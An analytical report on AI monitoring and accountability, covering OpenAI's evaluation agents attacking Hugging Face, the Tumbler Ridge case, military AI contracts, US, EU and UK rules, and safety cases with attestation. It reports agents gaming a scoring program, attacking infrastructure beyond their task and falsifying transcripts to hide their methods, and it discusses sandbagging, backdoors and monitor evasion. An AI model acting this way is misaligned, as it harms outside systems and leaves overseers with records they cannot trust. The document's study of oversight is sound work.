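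Monitoring coverage also failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was already monitoring the written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. This gap also limits what anyone can conclude from the March figures. The absence of top-severity alerts among coding agents gave no information about agents in hacking tests, which had more reason to attack something and fewer guardrails to stop them.

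OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test for them. The estimate also covers only detection, and on 27 June people left the agents running even after getting an alert.

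In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also tested the protections in its customers' versions. Its production instructions and the software around the model could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. A separate system, in which another model reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results suggest that customers were better protected than Hugging Face was, but they do not show whether the protections worked in actual use.

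OpenAI has changed its rules for responding to alerts as well as its monitors. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to stop the run if someone had rated the alert as severe. Staff may start to dismiss these alerts quickly if most of them are false, so it would be useful to know how often staff invoke the rule and how many pauses prove justified.

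Shutting down the models also took more than one attempt. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models by 23 July, then found another low-traffic version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can find and stop a particular kind of evaluation across the company.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. This was enough to establish who organised the work, how the attack grew out of attempts to fool the test's scoring program, and that some agents joined in even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

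There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though always on a small scale. The agents did this to hide how they had obtained their answers, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would read the transcripts.

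OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This may be compatible with the 7% if the two findings refer to different records. An inspector would want to settle this, because an agent that can alter the evidence weakens review and later investigation even if the monitor works perfectly. In this case the agents' reasoning revealed the attempts, so the decline in monitorability is a problem for investigators too.

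The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The account of who saw which alert, and what they decided, therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June, the responders at OpenAI could have stopped the agents directly, but the company's options are more limited when the danger is a person outside it. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police.

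The suspect in a Canadian mass shooting had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account.

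OpenAI's rule was to contact the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it judged that the conversations did not meet this standard. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. The police confirmed this in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) and said they were reviewing the contents of electronic devices, social media and other online activity.

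Coverage, detection and review all worked here, eight months before the shooting, and OpenAI enforced its usage policy by banning the account. If any step failed, it was the decision not to tell the police, which a more accurate classifier would not have changed. The ban also meant that OpenAI could not learn anything from further conversations on that account.

Whether the decision was a mistake depends on what OpenAI could have known in June 2025. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year produce conversations like these, and one of their owners later attacks someone. If OpenAI referred them all, the police would investigate 999 people who weren't going to attack anyone, some of whom were writing fiction or in distress. OpenAI has cited the distress caused by police visits as a reason for restraint. If one in ten owners later attacked someone, the case for referral would be much stronger. To judge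 the rule, outsiders would need to know how many such accounts OpenAI finds, how many it refers and what happens afterwards. Even with those figures, nobody could say whether a call in June would have prevented a shooting the following February.

### What practitioners say about monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic have access to their models' internals and can assign many people to an investigation. Most organisations that use AI have neither advantage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of a wider group for NIST, the US standards agency. They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, shown here with illustrative examples from a hospital that uses an AI agent:

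| Category | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the agent still ask for approval after a model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does the monitor time out at busy hours? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Do staff understand the alerts? |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Is someone trying to extract patient records? |
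| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Do the logs comply with privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do patients get better care? |

The workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. The incidents suggest that the participants were right to emphasise human factors. Security research can improve a classifier, but on 27 June and in the Tumbler Ridge case the alert had already reached people, and the outcome depended on how they responded. One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

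Rao and colleagues say one of the main gaps is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Organisations don't know which tools are reliable, what to measure or how to report an incident, and each existing incident database uses its own criteria. Another gap is that nobody can see the whole system. The hospital can see what the agent did to its records but not the model's activations, while the developer may not know what the agent was for unless the hospital tells it. Contracts can prevent them from combining what they know, and so can privacy law, because activity logs may contain personal data.

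Practitioners also face problems that better standards would not remove. A measure that suits one use may be useless for another, and a model's answers to the same request vary. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Reviewers may not keep up as the number of users grows, and qualified staff are hard to find. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer's monitor does not cover. Companies also have to weigh oversight against competitive pressure.

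These findings come from anonymous comments in workshop notes and from published papers, so they show which problems practitioners worry about but not how often monitoring fails. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, over a year before the attack on Hugging Face, but participants had already raised concerns about unclear incident plans and poor information sharing, both of which mattered in 2026.

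Taylor and colleagues asked a smaller group of 25 people from frontier developers, government, nonprofits and universities how oversight is likely to change. Besides behaviour, written reasoning and model internals, the study examines two less familiar sources of evidence. One is the memory where a system keeps information between steps, which inspectors can easily read if it is ordinary text. The other is training that makes models more honest, which could let investigators learn something by asking a model what it did.

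For each source, Taylor and colleagues looked at what current oversight depends on, how that could disappear, and what developers could do to keep it. They recommend that developers track and report such changes, design systems that people can still inspect, and invest in other methods in case the current ones stop working. The interviews are expert opinion about the future, which is weaker evidence than measurement, but the institute's later measurements of monitorability agree with them. The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much would be lost, because without readable reasoning Wijk and colleagues would have known what the agents did but had far less evidence of why.

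### What the published record leaves out

Records and incidents have an advantage over experiments because the consequences are real and nobody has to guess whether a planted flaw resembles a natural one. They also reveal failures that a test of a classifier can't, such as an alert that people misjudge. But the false tip and the attack on Hugging Face both happened during the companies' own testing or internal work, and OpenAI's agents lacked the guardrails its customers get. Of the three incidents, only Tumbler Ridge involved a member of the public using a finished product.

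Counting incidents is a poor way to measure how safe these systems are. The number that becomes public is

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, detects 10% of them and publishes every one it detects, for a total of 10. The next year it has 50 incidents but detects 60%, so it publishes 30. The company has become safer and better at monitoring, but its record looks worse because the number of published incidents has tripled.

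Outsiders helped make all three incidents public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about the false tip, whereas Anthropic's report does not name the organisations affected. The Wall Street Journal revealed the debate inside OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge suspect. Incidents that affect nobody outside the company are probably less likely to become public, even if they expose the same weaknesses.

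Companies also influence what independent investigators publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and their openness about the terms makes the report more credible. But when both reports came out, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

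Reporting duties could reduce this dependence on what companies choose to publish, but they can't make a company report something it never found. Anthropic discovered its January incident only because it went back to its transcripts in August. If regulators or customers judged developers by the number of incidents they reported, a developer that never searched its transcripts would look safer than one that searched and found an incident.

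## What governments require and what developers give them

A government can require an AI developer to report incidents and can ask to test the developer's model. A developer that sells to a government can limit what the government does with the model. People arguing about military AI often conflate a government's checks on a model with a developer's checks on how a government uses it. The government wants to know whether the model works and whether anyone has tampered with it, while the developer wants to know whether the government is keeping its promises. That depends more on the government's purposes and legal authority than on the model.

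A developer can monitor how a military customer uses its model only if it has some access to the running system, and that access gives the customer good reason to distrust the developer.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use by the US Department of War, the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

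The department can use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI does not supply a version without guardrails or install anything on edge devices, machines such as drones that run software on board. OpenAI runs its own classifiers and can update them. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. The company writes that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

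Anthropic had much less access to its own models in the department's systems. The models came with a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. The limits on use were purely contractual, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

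OpenAI's arrangement is therefore an improvement for a developer that wants to check its customer, because OpenAI can at least tell whether its classifiers are running. It is harder to establish whether they flag what they should. OpenAI's post gives no miss rate, and published miss rates for chemistry questions or hacking requests are a poor guide to performance on intelligence reports. AISI wrote in December that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". Yet OpenAI writes of both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that it is "confident that this cannot happen". It bases this partly on the contract and existing law, but the classifiers can't support such a strong claim.

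### What a classifier can observe of each red line

A classifier can detect a violation only if the violation changes the text it reads.

| Red line | What OpenAI's classifiers could observe | What decides whether someone has crossed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Names, personal records, the number of people looked up through OpenAI | Nationality, legal authority, purpose, and what other systems do |
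| Directing autonomous weapons | Target lists, images, commands to connected tools | Whether a person makes the decision to fire |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The case file and the model's recommendation | Whether an official really reviews it |

The surveillance rule depends heavily on intent. OpenAI and the department added wording on 2 March under which nobody may "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans at home. The addition also covers personal data that the government buys commercially, which closes an obvious gap. But an analyst who searches Americans' messages with legal authority and one who does so without it may type the same words. Suppose that 1,000 sessions a day analyse such messages and 10 of them are unlawful. If the texts do not differ, a classifier flags the same share of both groups, and

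P(unlawful, given a flag) = 10/1,000 = 1%,

which is what it was before the classifier ran.

Counting lookups across sessions could help, but not if the department splits the work among suppliers, because OpenAI sees only its own traffic. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by May the department had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

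The agreement's limit on intelligence agencies is much easier to enforce. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI can refuse to give those agencies accounts, although it can't stop another office from passing results to them.

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limit. This reading is clearest for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date. But the words about human control have no date, and a lawyer for the department might read them differently.

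OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which cloud-only deployment prevents. This rules out a drone that keeps choosing targets with OpenAI's model after losing its radio link, but a weapon could still receive the model's output over a network. A classifier might detect a list of coordinates, but software that OpenAI does not run would determine whether the list goes to an officer for approval or straight to a launcher.

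Automated decisions raise a similar problem, because the model's recommendation doesn't show whether an official read it. A record of how long each review took would help more than a better classifier, because it would show, for example, that an official who approved 400 cases in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each.

The cleared staff may be OpenAI's best source of information, since they can ask what a project is for. Their usefulness depends on how many projects they see and whether anyone has to answer them, and the post specifies neither. If they discover a violation, secrecy rules will probably keep them from telling the public, and OpenAI's stated remedy is to terminate the contract. The published terms include no role for an outside evaluator, such as the METR staff who work inside Anthropic. So OpenAI may be able to satisfy itself that the department is complying, but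 nobody else can check its judgement.

### The dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day the government broke with Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the department had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might allow someone to sabotage government systems.

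The department mainly argues that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael also expressed fears that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

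Anthropic argues that the two limits reflect what its models can do reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On sabotage, the company submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the department and cloud providers would test before using. The government did not rebut this evidence.

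On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was considering a parallel designation under a different law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were sufficient grounds for the designation. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a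 supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

The evidence on auditing supports part of each side's case. Testing before deployment would not reliably reveal a backdoor that a supplier had planted. In AuditBench, the investigating agent usually missed the best-hidden behaviours, even though none depended on a secret cue. The department's fear is therefore hard to dismiss on technical grounds. But it applies equally to models from every other supplier, so it cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic. If the department could verify a model's internals, the case would depend much less on whom it trusts.

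OpenAI's agreement makes the technical argument look odd. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, whereas OpenAI can update classifiers on a system in use, and a bad update could block a legitimate request during an operation. That power makes OpenAI's monitoring useful, but it is also close to the interference the department said it feared. A monitor that only recorded traffic and sent the records to a cleared third party would reduce this risk, but it could not stop anything.

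The department can continue to exclude Claude for now. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

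### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order Trump signed in June, gives the government a way to check developers' models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

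Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps them choose. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement.

The process measures what a model can do, not whether its guardrails work. A high score means that the guardrails matter a great deal, but the model could have excellent guardrails or none. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and models can deliberately underperform.

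The government could use the same access to attack the guardrails. Ten testers working eight hours a day for 20 days would put in 1,600 hours. If they found no bypass, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the bypass rate of 3/1,600 per hour, or one bypass every 533 hours of similar work. That would be far stronger evidence than a week of testing by one person, but the order does not require such a test.

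In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

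Under the order, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for developing the process. But consultation is not an independent check if the NSA's director makes the final decision.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. A realistic hacking test may also contain unfixed vulnerabilities, and it would show attackers what the government can detect. Liu's proposal is compatible with this secrecy because her assessors could work inside the same secure facilities. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out the criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital or bank can learn how to qualify without seeing the test questions.

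### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require some checks on developers. It would cover companies that have AI contracts worth at least $100 million with the department and meet other conditions. The department's 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so the bill is clearly aimed at the largest suppliers. Anthropic had one of those contracts, but the bill probably wouldn't cover it because the department has cancelled its work.

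Covered companies would report their security practices, who has access to model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded guardrails or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. According to Vincent, they would have 72 hours after discovery to report national security incidents such as the theft of weights. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, starting when they discovered that the problem was material.

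These deadlines leave some room for delay, because a company could spend weeks deciding whether an agent's strange action was material, and the seven days would begin only when it decided. Requiring a preliminary notice whenever a serious investigation opens would prevent much of this delay but cause more false alarms. The certification is also limited, because a company could truthfully certify that its list of known evasions was complete while its monitors missed most evasions. If companies also had to report monitoring coverage and the results of planted test cases, the department could judge how far to trust an empty list.

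The bill was still a proposal in early December. Gillibrand had introduced a related bill, S. 4656, in June, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Armed Services Committee. According to PolicyRisk's *S4656*, the related bill has the same 72-hour and seven-day periods and would require the defence secretary to notify Congress's armed services committees within seven days. This would let people outside the department see some of what goes wrong there.

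Some of these provisions may pass as part of the annual defence bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's insider-threat reporting provision as part of that bill. A milder June amendment, posted on the House Rules Committee's website (2026), would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats. The Senate proposal gives the secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules, so even if it became law at the end of December, the rules might not exist until late June 2027.

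### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Developers must document their testing, build the systems to record events automatically, and give users enough information to interpret the output. People must be able to oversee a system and stop it. After release, developers must keep monitoring its performance and report serious incidents. A person significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. A company could provide this explanation without understanding the model's activations.

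Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a European equivalent of OpenAI's agreement.

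Defence ministries therefore write their own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. The relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their roles, and the system must be demonstrably reliable. The ministry's general safety rules also require a safety case when equipment could injure people, so the project must argue that the evidence is sufficient.

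| Text | Who checks whom | Kind of evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agreement | The developer checks the government | Classifier records, closest to a log; test results for autonomous systems | Contract |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government checks the developer | Test result, for hacking ability only | Voluntary |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | The government checks the developer | Incident reports and certification, closest to a log | Proposed |
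| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Regulators and users check the developer | Logs, test results and, for some decisions, an explanation | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The European Commission checks the developer | Test results and incident reports | Applies |
| JSP 936 with general safety rules | The ministry checks its own projects and suppliers | Test results, explanations for users and an argued case | Ministry directive |

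OpenAI's agreement is the only one of these in which a developer checks a government. None of the American texts calls for an explanation of why a model acted as it did. This omission is defensible because explanation methods often fail in tests where researchers know the right answer. A rule requiring explanations today would mostly produce plausible text that nobody could check.

### Accountability without readable reasoning

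O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that capabilities must not advance in ways that make systems harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

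In law, it often matters whether an act was planned or accidental, and whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. At Hugging Face, the agents' written reasoning helped investigators with both questions. Korbak and colleagues had warned that such reasoning was an imperfect source of evidence and might not remain available, and GPT-6 Astra can already do much more without writing anything down. If that trend continues, a company could truthfully tell a court that it does not know why its model attacked someone.

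*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. On that reasoning, a court may not need to know what happened inside a model to hold a company responsible for what its system publishes. Such liability also gives developers a financial reason to keep their models monitorable, since they pay for failures they could not see coming.

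The Hugging Face case also supports this reply. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning during the attack but was not running its monitor. A company can be held accountable for such a choice without any advance in interpretability.

Henry also notes that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigators' report mentions activations, and that the investigators could not query the main model afterwards. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. A duty to preserve a model after a serious incident would at least let investigators repeat the experiment. The EU AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems by requiring developers to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the inquiry.

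Liability works best when victims know that something happened to them. People who find a false summary of themselves on Google can sue, but an American whose messages an analyst searches on a classified network will probably never learn of it. O'Keefe and Winter's concern is most serious on such networks, but readable reasoning would solve only part of the problem. A model asked to summarise messages may accurately record how it does so, while only the analyst knows the unlawful purpose. To discover that purpose, someone outside the analyst's chain of command would need access to the logs and the legal authorisation for the search, as well as the power to question the analyst.

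## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A hospital that wants to put an AI agent on its network may receive test results, monitoring records and a signed statement about which software is running. Someone still has to argue from this evidence that the agent is safe enough for that hospital. A safety case sets out the argument in writing, with the evidence for each step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. A case for a homework chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model when it runs commands on a hospital's servers.

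The practice comes from British safety-critical industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to write safety cases. Carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings now use them too, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram and are supposed to keep it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

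### From a top claim to evidence

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of one class of harm above a threshold T. It follows from three smaller claims:

- The assistant can raise this risk above T only by helping novices along one known route.
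- If the guardrails stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below T.
- The guardrails will stay in place.

They divide the second claim further, until evidence can support or refute each piece. One piece is that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask, and another is that the testers are more skilled than the average novice.

The main evidence is a record of how long each tester needs to get harmful requests answered. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the test. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and, for each ban, adds the time a separate team needs to get a new account past identity checks. If a tester works for 10 hours and triggers two bans, and a new account takes 15 hours to get, the recorded time is 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 hours.

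A formula then turns effort into risk:

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how much time people will invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Guardrails delay success. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model has a 5% chance of success after 60 days, and getting the same answers past the guardrails takes another 40 days. The novice then reaches 5% on day 100. If 20 people a year would persist for 60 days but only 2 for 100 days, the guardrails cut the expected number of successes from about 1 a year to 0.1.

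Clymer and colleagues also simulated a new bypass that suddenly made all the guardrails useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that always fixes or restricts the assistant within one month would act in time. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days to prepare.

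Much of the evidence in this case is expert judgement, and some of it looks weaker now than in May 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that the assistant behaves the same in tests and in use because language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Frontier models now often recognise tests, which doesn't prove that they fake good behaviour but makes that assumption much harder to take for granted. The evidence that the guardrails will stay in place is that the developer has committed to its policies and that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the guardrails. This doesn't address the possibility that a developer's own setting disables them, as when one of Anthropic's settings switched off its biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months. The case's structure lets a reader see which claim each new fact undermines.

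AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a procedure for building such a case. They state what the guardrails must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the guardrails, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI, which helped write the example case, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers also need thresholds that connect test results to levels of risk. Without such thresholds, a developer who finds that a bypass took seven hours can't tell from that result whether to release the model.

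### A trusted monitor and a trusted backup

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem when an autopilot is too complex to verify. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM, describes an approach called run-time assurance. The autopilot flies the aircraft while a safety monitor checks its behaviour. If the autopilot malfunctions or steers towards danger, the monitor switches control to a recovery function. The engineers don't have to prove that the autopilot is correct, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet a level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The standard includes worked examples for ground-collision avoidance and for an autopilot based on machine learning.

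In ground-collision avoidance, engineers can calculate when the monitor has to act. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, needs 300 metres to pull out of the descent, reacts after one second, and measures its height to within 50 metres. The monitor must take over at a height of at least

300 + 100 × 1 + 50 = 450 metres.

Flight tests can check each of these numbers. Nobody can calculate a similar distance between a chemistry answer and a prohibited one.

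| Part | Aircraft | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | Height, speed and terrain | Exact for tool permissions; a learned judgement for the meaning of text |
| Monitor | A program simple enough to verify | The same for permissions; usually a neural network for text |
| Backup | Level the wings and climb | A fixed refusal for a chatbot; sometimes nothing safe for an agent in the middle of a task |
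| Opponent | None, since the ground doesn't look for gaps | Attackers, and possibly the model |

The aviation design carries over well to permissions, such as a block on unapproved tool calls, because engineers can verify the small program that enforces them. When the monitor is a classifier that judges text, the design carries over poorly because the classifier is itself a neural network, opaque in the same way as the model it monitors.

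The right fallback depends on the task. A chatbot can replace a suspicious answer with a fixed refusal, although even this can hurt someone who urgently needs medical information. If the monitor stops an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases, some records may end up in neither. The hospital can avoid this by using a database that automatically undoes unfinished changes. But it can't undo a sent email, so it would need to hold the agent's emails for approval. Developers who want a safe fallback therefore have to design the agent's tools so that it can be stopped safely at any point.

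### Showing that the tested guardrail is running

Test evidence applies to the system in use only if that system is the same as the one tested. A developer can show this with hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. Changing one character in a file changes its hash, and with a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The test report should list the hashes of the model's weights, the classifiers, their thresholds and the written policy.

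*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks such records before a new version goes into use. The gate verifies digital signatures and the records of how developers made the version, then allows, quarantines or blocks it and stores the decision. The gate can catch an honest mistake, but outsiders still have to trust the developer who runs it.

Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves to users that a guardrail ran on a particular response. The developer loads a program containing the guardrail into a sealed area of a computer, and the hardware computes the program's hash, m. The developer's agent runs inside this program and can remain secret. For a request x and a response r, the program computes

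d = Hash(x, r),

and the hardware signs m and d together. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that m matches the published guardrail, and that d matches the conversation.

Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the signed record and the response, and the checks detected all 210 changes. The guardrail and the agent ran 25–38% slower inside the sealed area. The computer cost under 20 cents per hour, which was 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

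A valid proof does not show that the guardrail works well. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe text in their test, so an unsafe answer could still come with a valid proof. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. They also note that users can check m only if the guardrail is public, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. A frontier developer that keeps its classifiers secret could give the expected hash to an auditor instead, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

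In these experiments, the classifier ran at an outside provider rather than in the sealed area, so the signature covered the code that called the classifier but not the weights that produced the verdict. A proof for one response also gives no information about responses without one, so Anthropic could have given its customers valid proofs throughout the eleven months when its contractors' traffic went unchecked.

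*KNOX* (2026) addresses another gap by signing the hashes of an agent's policy, the user's request and the applicable regulations together, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy. The signature doesn't show that the original policy was strict enough. Attestation also "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it" (*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, 2026), because users must trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever checks the signatures.

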